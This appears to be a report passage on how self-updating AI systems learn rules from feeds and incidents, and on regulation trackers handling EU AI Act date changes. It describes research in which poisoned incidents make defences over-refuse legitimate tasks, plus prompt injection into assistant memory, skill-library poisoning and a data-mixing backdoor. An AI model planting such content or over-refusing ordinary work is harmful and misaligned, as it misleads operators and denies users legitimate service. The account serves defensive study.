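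In the June version, telling Llama that the feed was ranked undid much of the effect, raising its recommendations of remote work from 50 to 85 per cent. But when Usman warned seven models in October that an untrusted ranking system might have favoured one side, the warning did not reliably help. The operator of an update loop should therefore not rely on a prompt warning that the feed may be biased.

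A model that reads 40 arguments for the office and none against should shift in favour of it, as a person would, so Llama's behaviour was not a malfunction. But the model has no information about what the selection left out. A system that learns about new threats or public sentiment from a ranked feed can therefore form a false picture from accurate items, and checking each item for truth would not reveal the problem.

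Stronger models may be less easily swayed. Usman tested three versions of GPT-5.6 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on six related decisions, and none changed its decisions significantly after reading 45 one-sided documents. But the tests covered only remote work and used synthetic posts, so it is hard to say how the same models would respond to slanted security reports.

Usman also offers a short test for whether a feed can steer a model's decisions. An operator shows the model five documents on one side of a question, then five on the other, and compares its decisions. Across 18 combinations of model and decision that were not used to design the test, it flagged nine, all of which later shifted under a full-length feed. It missed four others that also shifted, so a model that passes may still be open to steering.

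## Attacks that make a system write itself a bad rule

A standing rule based on a false headline affects later cases, including ones unrelated to the story. The damage therefore depends mostly on how broad the rule is and how long it takes someone to notice.

Deleting the headline that led to a rule does not undo the rule. A language model has usually restated the lesson in general terms, so a reviewer who finds a rule against adding people to private channels can't tell from its wording that it came from a malicious web page. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026), Giorgio Severi of Microsoft said that prompt injection is somewhat transient, but that content planted in an agent's memory can change its behaviour many times.

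Researchers have attacked several systems that rewrite their own rules, memory or skills, so these experiments are more relevant to update loops than the trading experiments are. But most of these systems learn from their own past work, and none of the attacks came through a news or regulatory feed.

### How a self-evolving defence turns an incident into a rule

A self-evolving defence is security software that writes new rules for an AI agent after an attack succeeds. Developers want it because attackers keep revising their prompts until one gets past a fixed filter. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) present one such system, SED, in *Self-Evolving Defense*. It changes the agent's instructions but never its weights.

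SED starts when the agent finishes a task. A language model judge reads the whole record, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the text that its tools returned, and decides whether the outcome was harmful. If it was, the judge describes what went wrong and cites the evidence. SED stores the record with this diagnosis, and another call to the model turns them into one or more rules. Each rule has a name, a description of the weakness, a scope, a list of warning signs, a list of responses and a note on how the harm happened.

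SED then files the new rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. It may merge the rule with an existing one, start a new branch, or place the rule under an existing general rule and widen that general rule to cover it. When the next request arrives, SED selects up to three rules whose text is closest in meaning to the request and puts them into the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them in the tree.

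On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides commands in the content an agent reads, SED reduced the attack success rate from 49 per cent to 0.4 per cent for an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. SED also did better than four other defences against attackers who revised their prompts after each failure, reducing the attack success rate from 98 to 18 per cent for one attack method and from 50 to 8 per cent for another.

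The design favours broad rules because a rule that matched only the original attack would miss the next variant. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a similar defence that instructs its rule-writing model to aim for the smallest set of general security principles. SED also learns only from harm and does not store refused tasks, so when a bad rule makes the agent turn away a legitimate user, it has no record of the mistake that could help correct the rule.

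### One incident that blocks legitimate requests

Over-refusal means rejecting legitimate requests because a rule is too broad. It can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it deliberately. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) used crafted prompts and poisoned training data to make safeguards block legitimate users. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that an adversary who cannot get a harmful answer from a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests.

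In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) caused lasting over-refusal in SED with a single incident. Their agent, built on Nvidia's open model Nemotron, worked in a simulated version of Slack, the workplace messaging service. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, SED's judge correctly classified the result as harmful, and SED wrote a rule. SED should have learned that the agent must not change a channel's membership on instructions found in a document, but it could instead learn that membership changes are themselves unsafe.

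Noor and Jiang then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks in each of ten runs. In a control condition, where SED had learned from one ordinary attack of a different kind, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After the poisoned incident it completed 18, and every run included at least one refusal. Success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100 per cent. The original attack failed in all 60 trials, so an operator who tracked only blocked attacks would not have noticed the refusals.

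The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52 per cent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36 per cent in the first. The confidence intervals overlap (38 to 65 per cent and 24 to 50 per cent), and Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the service that ran the models. All ten runs in the second batch also included refusals. Each batch repeats the same five tasks, so neither figure shows how often an agent would refuse a real company's membership requests.

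Further poisoned incidents did not broaden the rule, so an attacker needs only one. Later ordinary use weakened the effect, and the success rate recovered to roughly 60 to 65 per cent. But the rule stayed in memory, and requests to add several people at once remained affected.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, because otherwise nothing harmful happens and SED has nothing to learn from. Nemotron obeyed in 15 of 16 trials across Slack and a banking simulation, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b obeyed in 13 of 16. Two newer models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, never obeyed in 16 trials each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never obeyed in 16 trials of a separate banking test.

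That is reassuring only about these particular instructions. On a different benchmark, Le and colleagues found that Kimi K3 without a defence carried out planted instructions in 26 to 41 per cent of trials, depending on the type of work. An attacker who found an instruction that worked could presumably start the same process.

### Five direct attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, and none of their five attempts worked:

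- They tried to get their own text copied into a rule, but the rule-writing model restated the incident as a defensive lesson.
- They added many entries to memory to crowd out a useful rule, but SED selects rules by relevance, so the useful rule still ranked highly.
- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protective rule.
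- They placed forged evidence of harm, such as fake audit logs, in the text that tools returned. The judge rejected it in all ten cases.
- They divided a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless, and the judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

The forged evidence is the most relevant of these to update loops. It failed against SED because the judge based its decision on what the agent had done, not on claims in the text. A system that learns from threat reports or regulatory notices can't judge by actions, because the events happened elsewhere and the report is its only evidence. A forged report might therefore succeed against such a system, but nobody has tested this.

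### Over-broad rules without an attacker

SED's judge sometimes classified legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, and these mistakes could produce restrictive rules just as real attacks could. Noor and Jiang saw this happen when the agent added an internal colleague to a channel, summarised a restricted channel for an authorised user and made a legitimate change to a record. They did not measure how often it happens.

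These mistakes are easy to miss in a benchmark. According to Noor and Jiang, the released code for SED's AgentDojo test used the benchmark's security checker instead of the judge to decide which incidents to learn from. A deployed system has no such checker, so Noor and Jiang used the judge in their experiments.

Le and colleagues' own results give some idea of the harm to legitimate work. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and similar legitimate ones, SED wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful incidents. Applying these rules to the legitimate tasks raised the agent's refusal rate from 0 to 5.1 per cent and lowered its score from 66.9 to 64.7. When SED kept learning during the legitimate tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that looked criminal, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The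 judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the new rules then blocked similar ones.

An operator could reduce this risk by letting SED learn for a limited period and then freezing its rules. Le and colleagues tested this against an attacker who kept adapting. The attacker succeeded in 23.4 per cent of cases without a defence, 13.4 per cent when the rules were frozen after the first 100 cases, and 9.4 per cent when SED kept learning. In that test, freezing the rules provided about 70 per cent of the benefit of continuous learning, and it would also have given staff time to read them.

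### Teaching the system what to allow

One remedy for over-broad rules is to show the system a legitimate case alongside each attack. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does this. Each entry in the defence's memory states when to block a certain kind of request and which similar requests to allow. The system also learns from wrongful refusals and can revise or delete an entry that causes them.

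Choi and colleagues poisoned this memory at a rate of 20 per cent. Their attacker controlled the feedback that the system learned from but could not see its internals. Trying to get harmful requests accepted raised the attack success rate only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, while trying to get harmless requests refused raised false refusals from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. Noor and Jiang cite these figures as a sign that poisoning a defence harms its usefulness more than its security, as they also found in SED.

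The rise of 4.6 percentage points cannot be compared directly with the 64-point fall in SED, because Choi and colleagues measured refusals across a general set of harmless requests, whereas Noor and Jiang tested only the kind of request that the bad rule covered. A rule that blocked every membership request would barely change an average over all requests.

An attacker who could write directly to Membrane's memory raised false refusals to 32.1 per cent. Choi and colleagues brought them back to 10.8 per cent by using provenance, meaning verifiable information about where an entry came from. They gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in memory searches. As a result, a genuine new lesson also has little influence until someone vets it.

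Paired examples don't remove the problem even without poisoning. Choi and colleagues ran Membrane on 12 streams of requests that included an unfamiliar attack, and false refusals rose on 11 of them as the system learned. In the worst case, the false refusal rate rose from 5.1 to 17 per cent while the attack success rate fell from 73.9 to 34.5 per cent. Operators would need to measure both rates to see this trade-off, which many would accept.

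### Testing a new rule for broadness

Noor and Jiang tried two fixes for SED. The first, borrowed from Membrane, gave the rule-writing model a matching legitimate example along with the attack. The second automatically checked whether each new rule was too broad before SED stored it, and needed no hand-picked example.

In the broadness check, a model first invents eight legitimate requests of the same general kind as the attack. For a membership attack, these include adding one person, adding several people and inviting someone from outside. The check then looks for two signs that the rule is too broad. The rule may apply to a kind of action regardless of who requested it, or a model may judge that it would block some of the eight requests. If the rule fails, the rule-writing model gets up to two attempts to narrow it without losing the ability to detect the original attack. If both attempts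 fail, SED keeps the narrowest version that still detects the attack, even if that version blocks some legitimate requests.

The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks that the agent completed. The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only the two tasks that it could complete reliably without poisoning.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
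| Poisoned, with a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

Both repairs helped, and the original attack stayed blocked with either. Neither is clearly better, since a different one did better on each model and their confidence intervals overlap on Nemotron. But when the user asked to add several people at once, Nemotron completed the task in eight of ten runs with the broadness check and three of ten with the single example, presumably because one example cannot represent every legitimate variant.

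Of the 25 rules that went through the check, 15 were already narrow enough, nine became narrower and one stayed too broad. Some of the remaining refusals happened under rules that correctly exempted requests from the user. The agent refused those requests anyway because they resembled the attack. The operator would have to test the agent with the new rule on legitimate tasks to find this problem, because it doesn't show in the rule's text.

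A similar remedy has failed before. Twenty years ago, researchers were building systems that automatically wrote filters against internet worms. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an attacker could make such a system write filters that blocked legitimate traffic. Other researchers suggested checking each new filter against a collection of normal traffic. In a follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that this would not work for traffic with certain common characteristics, and devised two attacks that the check could not stop. The broadness check applies the same idea to invented requests instead of recorded traffic. Noor and Jiang report no test of it against an attacker who knows how it works, so the 88 per cent figure may be optimistic.

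### True cases that teach a false lesson

Some agents review their past work and write down general lessons for later tasks. An attacker can sometimes make them write a bad lesson without a harmful incident or even a wrong answer. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave such agents unusual problems, each with a solution that was correct for that problem but wrong for most others. They added plausible warnings that not using these solutions would have terrible consequences. The agents turned these cases into general rules and applied them to ordinary problems.

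The accuracy of an agent using GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9 to 28.6 per cent on mathematics problems and from 93.1 to 69.4 per cent on medical questions. It fell only from 100 to 96.5 per cent on tasks that required tools, but the agent took more than twice as many steps, which costs the operator money.

Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable because they are better at drawing general lessons. Their mathematics results fit this, since two agents using the older GPT-4o stayed at about 40 per cent accuracy. Their medical results suggest the opposite, since the GPT-4o agents fell to between 43 and 45 per cent, well below GPT-5.4. The agents also ran on different software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

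This attack is hard to prevent in a system that learns from threat reports. A report may accurately describe a rare attack and the emergency measure that stopped it, so a fact-checker would rightly approve it. The system then wrongly applies the emergency measure to ordinary cases. A test like the broadness check might catch this mistake.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Companies already try to plant standing rules in other people's AI systems. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that websites were adding hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page. The same request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

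Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were all legitimate businesses from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding the buttons made the technique easy, and its makers marketed it as a way to get a site into the memory of AI assistants.

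These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and Microsoft does not report how many users ended up with a planted memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The technique is a prompt injection that needs a click, unlike a false item in a feed that a system reads by itself.

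For update loops, what the companies tried to plant matters more than how they did it. A memory that a site is trustworthy affects how the assistant evaluates everything it later reads there. Microsoft warns that this trust could extend to the site's comment sections, where anyone can post. In an automatic system, one planted rule about sources could likewise let in many false items that the system would otherwise have treated as doubtful.

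Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so this kind of rule is easier to remove than most. But users have to suspect a problem before they look, and a slightly biased recommendation gives them little reason to suspect one.

### Skills that outlive their source

Some agents also write skills, which are reusable procedures or pieces of code that they store in a library. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SkillJack* whether deleting the source of a bad skill removes its effect. They planted records of past tasks in which a harmful action had a harmless description, and let the agent's software turn them into skills. In 10 of 25 test tasks, the software then selected a skill that broke a safety policy. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still did so in eight.

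Converting the planted records into skills also made the attack harder to detect. A language model that checked for malicious content flagged 98.5 per cent of the records but only 11.4 per cent of the skills made from them. An operator should therefore check the finished rule as well as the incoming item, and preferably compare the two. Ying and colleagues used one model throughout and did not carry out the harmful actions, so they measured which skills the software selected but not how much damage would follow.

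The method works better on some systems and tasks than on others. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated SkillJack's attack on two other systems, and the complete harmful behaviour became part of a skill in three of nine attempts on one system and in none of nine on the other. *SkillPoison*'s own attack uses only records of tasks that the agent completed correctly. It selects cases in which a certain shortcut happened to be right, so that the agent learns to use the shortcut everywhere. Its success rate reached 95.7 per cent on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but no more than 37 per cent on programming tasks.

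Zhang and colleagues describe this as poisoning through verified successes, which is only partly accurate. The records were genuine, but the attacker attached notes that credited each success to the shortcut. The system had verified the task results but not the notes, which caused much of the harm. Without them, accuracy on one of the language tests recovered from 24 to 96 per cent.

A bad skill can also spread. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed malicious skills in a library that coding agents consult when they write new ones. The agents copied the harmful code into their own skills on 20 to 42 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and could copy it again from those skills on later tasks. When the researchers removed the skills they had planted, three of six models kept producing infected skills. A fixed instruction discouraging such copying reduced the rate to 6.7 per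 cent or less, but an operator has to know about the problem to add it.

### Retraining on collected text

A system that retrains on collected text stores what it learns in its weights, where nobody can read it as a rule. Operators can inspect each new batch before using it, or train a test model on that batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that a batch can pass both checks and still cause harm when the operator mixes it with clean text.

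In their clearest experiment, they told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its other behaviours. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

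More data of the same kind should dilute a poison, so the result needs an explanation. In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, and training tends to attribute the German to the task. The ordinary lists show that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. If p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

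L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(b + qn))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants b and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of b = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated text (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula matches the general pattern of the results, but it does not explain why one of the models learned the behaviour from a very large amount of poison alone. Clarke and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

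They found a smaller effect with a harmful behaviour when they trained a model on examples of an assistant cheating on its grading, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead honest answers under a normal prompt, the figure was 15.7 per cent. It stayed at 4.5 per cent under the normal prompt, so a test that used only normal prompts would have missed the increase.

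Clarke and colleagues ran their language experiments on two small open models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They mostly used a form of training that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. They did not test large models or training from scratch. The experiments prove that inspecting a batch on its own can miss a backdoor, but they don't show how often this would happen in a large model, or with news text that nobody had designed to plant a backdoor.

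The number of poisoned examples seems to matter at least as much as their share of the data. One model learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text was mixed in. An operator who collects millions of pages therefore can't dismiss an attacker who can publish a few hundred.

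This kind of backdoor could affect a deployed system such as Sangfor's guardrail. The guardrail's retraining data mixes harmful and harmless examples of similar form, the kind of contrast that strengthened the backdoor, and its tests would not reveal a behaviour that needs an unknown trigger. But Sangfor's staff confirm each threat and its software generates the examples, so an outsider would struggle to insert a consistent trigger. Sangfor also retrains from the original base model each time, so it could remove a backdoor by leaving out the bad examples.

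A system that trains directly on collected articles has less protection. Articles from one outlet often share a layout or a standard phrase, and such a feature could act as a trigger even if nobody intended it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such identifying features before mixing the data, but have not tested whether this works.

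## Automatic updates from regulation trackers

The hardest task for a regulation tracker is working out what a genuine legal change requires, who must comply and when it takes effect. Mistakes in this task can happen without an attack, and a system that updates automatically can turn each one into a standing rule.

### How the EU moved the dates of its AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The duties for that software were due to start on 2 August 2026.

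The European Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's public regulation tracker. The European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties had been due to apply. It moved some dates, left others unchanged and added new ones.

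| Duty | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as toys (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
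| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

If a lender's tracker had stored the date 2 August 2026 and never updated it, it would have switched on the high-risk duties 16 months early, and the lender would have paid for checks that no law yet required. Postponing the whole Act in response to the amendment would have been a worse mistake, because the lender would have missed duties that did apply. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendment did not change the start date of the general transparency duties.

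### From a notice to the text in force

The tracker must first confirm that a notice is genuine. In the summer of 2026, a forged announcement of a further delay would have looked plausible, since real delays were in the news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false regulatory stories changed most of a trading agent's decisions. Unlike a trading agent, a tracker has time to look for the act in the Official Journal, where every act has a number.

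Requiring the original source also protects against honest mistakes. A timeline from FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives 2 July 2026 as the date the amendment entered into force, which is 25 days too early. The error would matter little to a reader, because the timeline's dates for the high-risk duties are correct, but a tracker that copied the wrong date would have applied the new rules while the old ones were still law.

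A tracker can also record a draft as law. The delay was only a proposal for eight months. After the EU's institutions had adopted the text in June, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope, described the new dates and added that the text still had to be published and enter into force. Software that extracted the dates without that condition would have changed its rules too soon. This would have done no harm here, but if the text had been published ten days later, the old duties would have started before the delay took effect. A tracker therefore needs to store each text's status along with its content, as Digital Policy Alert does by labelling the earlier stages "under deliberation".

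A genuine law may also apply in only some of the places where a firm does business. In July 2026, an amendment to Regulation B, the US federal rule on equal access to credit, removed the test under which a lending policy could count as discrimination because of its effects alone. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that lenders are still subject to similar state laws. If a tracker had responded by removing its check for discriminatory effects in every state, the lender could have breached a state law even though the tracker had interpreted the federal change correctly.

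The design by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would handle this by keeping one list of common goals, such as non-discrimination, and mapping each goal to the law of each jurisdiction. Where the laws conflict, it would send the question to a person. Nobody has tested whether this prevents such mistakes, and research on the problem is scarce. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) reviewed 61 studies of related legal software, 57 of which tested only one jurisdiction.

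The tracker may find the right law but not its current wording. An amending act is usually a list of edits. The EU's amendment, for example, replaces point (c) in one paragraph of Article 113, so anyone who reads only the original Act sees the old dates. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, tested whether a language model could make such edits to four major German laws. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced exactly the right text for 50.3 per cent of 908 amended paragraphs. When it had to apply several amendments in sequence, 2.79 on average, its accuracy fell to 20.5 per cent, since a mistake in one edit can leave the next without the text it is meant to change.

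The model's texts scored much better than that on standard measures of similarity, from 93 to 99 per cent. A similarity score hardly changes when one number in a paragraph is wrong, although that number may be the whole point of the law. When a legal expert examined 100 of the imperfect texts, 78 needed only trivial corrections but only 51 had a minimal to moderate legal impact, so many errors were easy to correct but still serious.

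The exact-match figures probably understate what a good system could do today. The model was small even by 2025 standards, and Prior and colleagues had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDF files, which introduced further errors. They cite a 2008 Japanese system that processed structured text with 99.47 per cent accuracy, using 16 text patterns and no language model. Trackers may improve more if governments publish amendments in a structured format than if developers use a better model.

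Official consolidated texts don't fully solve the problem either, because they can be late. A German data protection law that took effect on 14 May 2024 was still missing from the government's consolidated collection on 30 July 2025. People, like software, sometimes apply outdated rules. In October 2019, a German court barred evening matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium under noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier.

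When a tracker finds two similar documents, it has to decide whether the newer one replaces the older. An exploratory analysis in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) suggests that language models treat close resemblance between two documents as evidence that one replaces the other. That would help a forger, who can easily copy the title and layout of a real regulation.

### Dates, transitional rules and exceptions

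Language models often choose the wrong version of a law even when several are available. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, describe two opposite failures in answers about German law. Models apply old rules when the law was amended after their training data ended, and they apply new rules to events that an older version governs. The second failure also appears in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil judgments. According to Bae, nine models strongly favoured the newer law in this test.

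Putting a date on a document does little to prevent this. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave models the same evidence and question with two different current dates, one before the evidence was superseded and one after. The dates alone rarely made the models change their answer. When the text stated when the evidence stopped being valid, a large Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47 to 50, depending on the format. A tracker should therefore store "valid until 1 December 2027" with a rule instead of a publication date, and preferably have ordinary code compare the dates.

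The date that matters may be outside the main text of the law. Bae studied a Korean rule that decides whether a company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax and financing benefits. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rule as a program and compared its results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the program matched 83 to 86 per cent of the statements without the addendum and 89 to 90 per cent with it. A tracker that checked only the numbers in the law would have missed the addendum, which mattered more than the change in revenue limits. Applying the 2025 revenue limits to every year from 2015 to 2023 changed only 3.5 per cent of decisions on company size.

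Under the EU's amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a rule that only compares today's date with 2 December 2027 would wrongly apply the duties to many older systems. An automatic update could also end the exemption if it changed the design significantly.

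A tracker that relies on a short summary can give companies a start date for the wrong duties. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* lists machinery among the products whose duties begin on 2 August 2028. But the amendment also moved the EU's machinery law to a different part of Annex I, and for most purposes the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that part. Machine makers will instead get comparable requirements through their own sector's law.

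Some exceptions have no settled meaning. The Korean addendum leaves unclear whether a company that lost its protected status in 2018 could then claim the ordinary three-year grace period. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual statements, of which 130 fit the reading Bae had chosen. No court or ministry has decided the question. A program has to apply one reading, and its output will look as certain as any other unless its designers mark the point as disputed.

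### How accurately language models write legal rules

A rule's measured accuracy depends on what the tester compares it with. Bae had four language models write programs for the Korean rule. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9 per cent of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89 per cent. Most studies use the first kind of comparison, in which a model scores well by sharing the tester's interpretation, including any mistakes. The second kind is also an imperfect measure of error, because companies sometimes misreport their status and Bae's program leaves out the ownership tests, which seem to account for about a third of its disagreements with the statements.

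The averages also hide large failures. For companies that the addendum protected, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that matched 93.5 per cent of the 2015 statements when it received the addendum, and 34.8 per cent when it received a fixed list of articles without the addendum. Other models reached the same answer by a different legal route. In Bae's planned comparison, therefore, no way of supplying the law was better for all four models, so an operator would have to test the model it uses.

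Judging whether a system complies with a law is a related task. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models rated compliance with the AI Act on a five-point scale and gave the same score as the median human expert in 38 to 60 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini rated compliance too high in 54 per cent of cases, while the larger o3 rated it too low in 41 per cent. These models are now old, and an exact match on a five-point scale is a strict test. But an operator that switched from o3-mini to o3 would have gone from lenient judgements to harsh ones although the law had not changed.

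A human reviewer won't catch every mistake, because incomplete rules can look good. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed test specifications that models had written from food-safety regulations. They rated the specifications highly for clarity and completeness, but their comments also described missing clauses and invented details. *Executable Governance for AI* reports rules close to human-written ones, but warns that its compact rule format may not capture conditions about time. Most of the AI Act's changes were conditions of that kind.

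Instructing a model to rely on the rule does not reliably fix the problem. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested this on several open models, and the only statistically significant effect was a 2.8 percentage point drop in accuracy in one small model. These measurements cover reading, editing or applying law, but none covers the whole process from an official notice to a rule in live use, so the overall error rate of an automatic tracker is unknown.

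### A lender that kept applying an old policy

Guda and colleagues describe a tracker problem in a working system whose agents checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. About four in five cases went through automatically on the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers. The agents looked up the lender's identity-check policy in a document store supplied by an automatic feed from the compliance team. A person had to approve each new version before it entered the live store.

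The compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. The feed delivered the new version, but nobody had approved it yet, so the agents kept applying the old one and asking those applicants for the check. Neither the agents nor the monitoring software detected the problem. Internal audit eventually found it and treated it as a control failure that might also count as unfair treatment of customers.

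This was the lender's own policy, not a new law, and no attacker was involved. Guda and colleagues do not report how long the delay lasted or how many applicants it affected. They also describe the approval step inconsistently, in one place as the cause of the delay and in another as a remedy introduced after the failure. Their account is still the most direct evidence from a real deployment that a review meant to block bad rules can also leave an existing one in place.

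The proposed repair has two parts. First, the dates that the compliance team sets for a policy would take priority over its approval date, so an agent could not use an expired policy merely because it was the latest approved version. Second, if a newer version had arrived but was still waiting for approval, the agent would send the affected cases to human reviewers instead of deciding them under either version.

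The repair delays decisions that might otherwise be wrong, which is usually worthwhile in lending. But if a pending change affected every case, reviewers would receive five times their normal number of cases. A forged policy could cause the same overload without being approved, because its arrival alone would stop the automatic decisions. The lender would need to check where a document came from before treating it as a possible replacement for the current policy. Guda and colleagues do not report trying the repair in the live system.

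A pending-version check would have worked well for the AI Act. A lender that received the amendment on 24 July had nine days to approve the new date before the old one. If approval took longer, the tracker would have referred the decision to a person on 2 August instead of switching on the old duties.

### Akhtyamov's test of an admission gate

An admission gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. Akhtyamov measured how much such a gate helps when a lending system has to adapt to a new interpretation of a rule. The experiment was a simulation without language models. A fixed program acted as the agent, and a random search over a short list of possible edits proposed the changes.

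The simulated agent worked through 23,000 alerts about companies whose owners' names had matched a watch list or similar source. It flagged a company if the match was of a relevant type and the owner held at least 25 per cent through the first company in the ownership chain. After 70 per cent of the alerts, the rule changed in one of three ways: the threshold rose, some types of match stopped counting, or the threshold began to apply to the owner's effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the chain. An owner with 60 per cent of a company that in turn holds 40 per cent of another has an effective stake of 24 per cent, so the old rule would flag a company that the new one clears.

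All three changes made the old check flag too many companies. To repair it, the system first tried small edits, such as a higher threshold. If these kept failing, it tried replacing the whole check with another from a small library that always contained the right one.

### Why visible errors reward a looser screen

Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so they saw every wrongful flag but very few wrongful clearances. Suppose a proposed edit removes all 100 wrongful flags in a batch but also clears 300 companies that should stay flagged. Errors rise from 100 to 300, but the analysts can expect to see only 15 of the 300, so the edit appears to cut errors by 85 per cent.

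Real compliance teams probably face a similar imbalance, since customers complain when they are wrongly blocked but not when they are wrongly cleared. The 5 per cent audit rate is Akhtyamov's assumption, and a higher rate would weaken the effect.

Akhtyamov's gate instead tests each edit on past cases for which the right answer is known. An edit must pass two conditions. It must reduce the kind of error that prompted it by more than chance would explain, and it must not spoil more than 0.5 per cent of the cases that the current version gets right. For the first condition, let n be the number of past cases in which that kind of error is possible, b the number of errors that the edit fixes and c the number that it introduces. The improvement g and its variance v are

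g = (b − c)/n

v = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³

Let m be the number of past cases that the current version answers correctly, and r the number of these that the edit would make wrong. The gate admits the edit only if

g − 1.96√v > 0 and r/m ≤ 0.005

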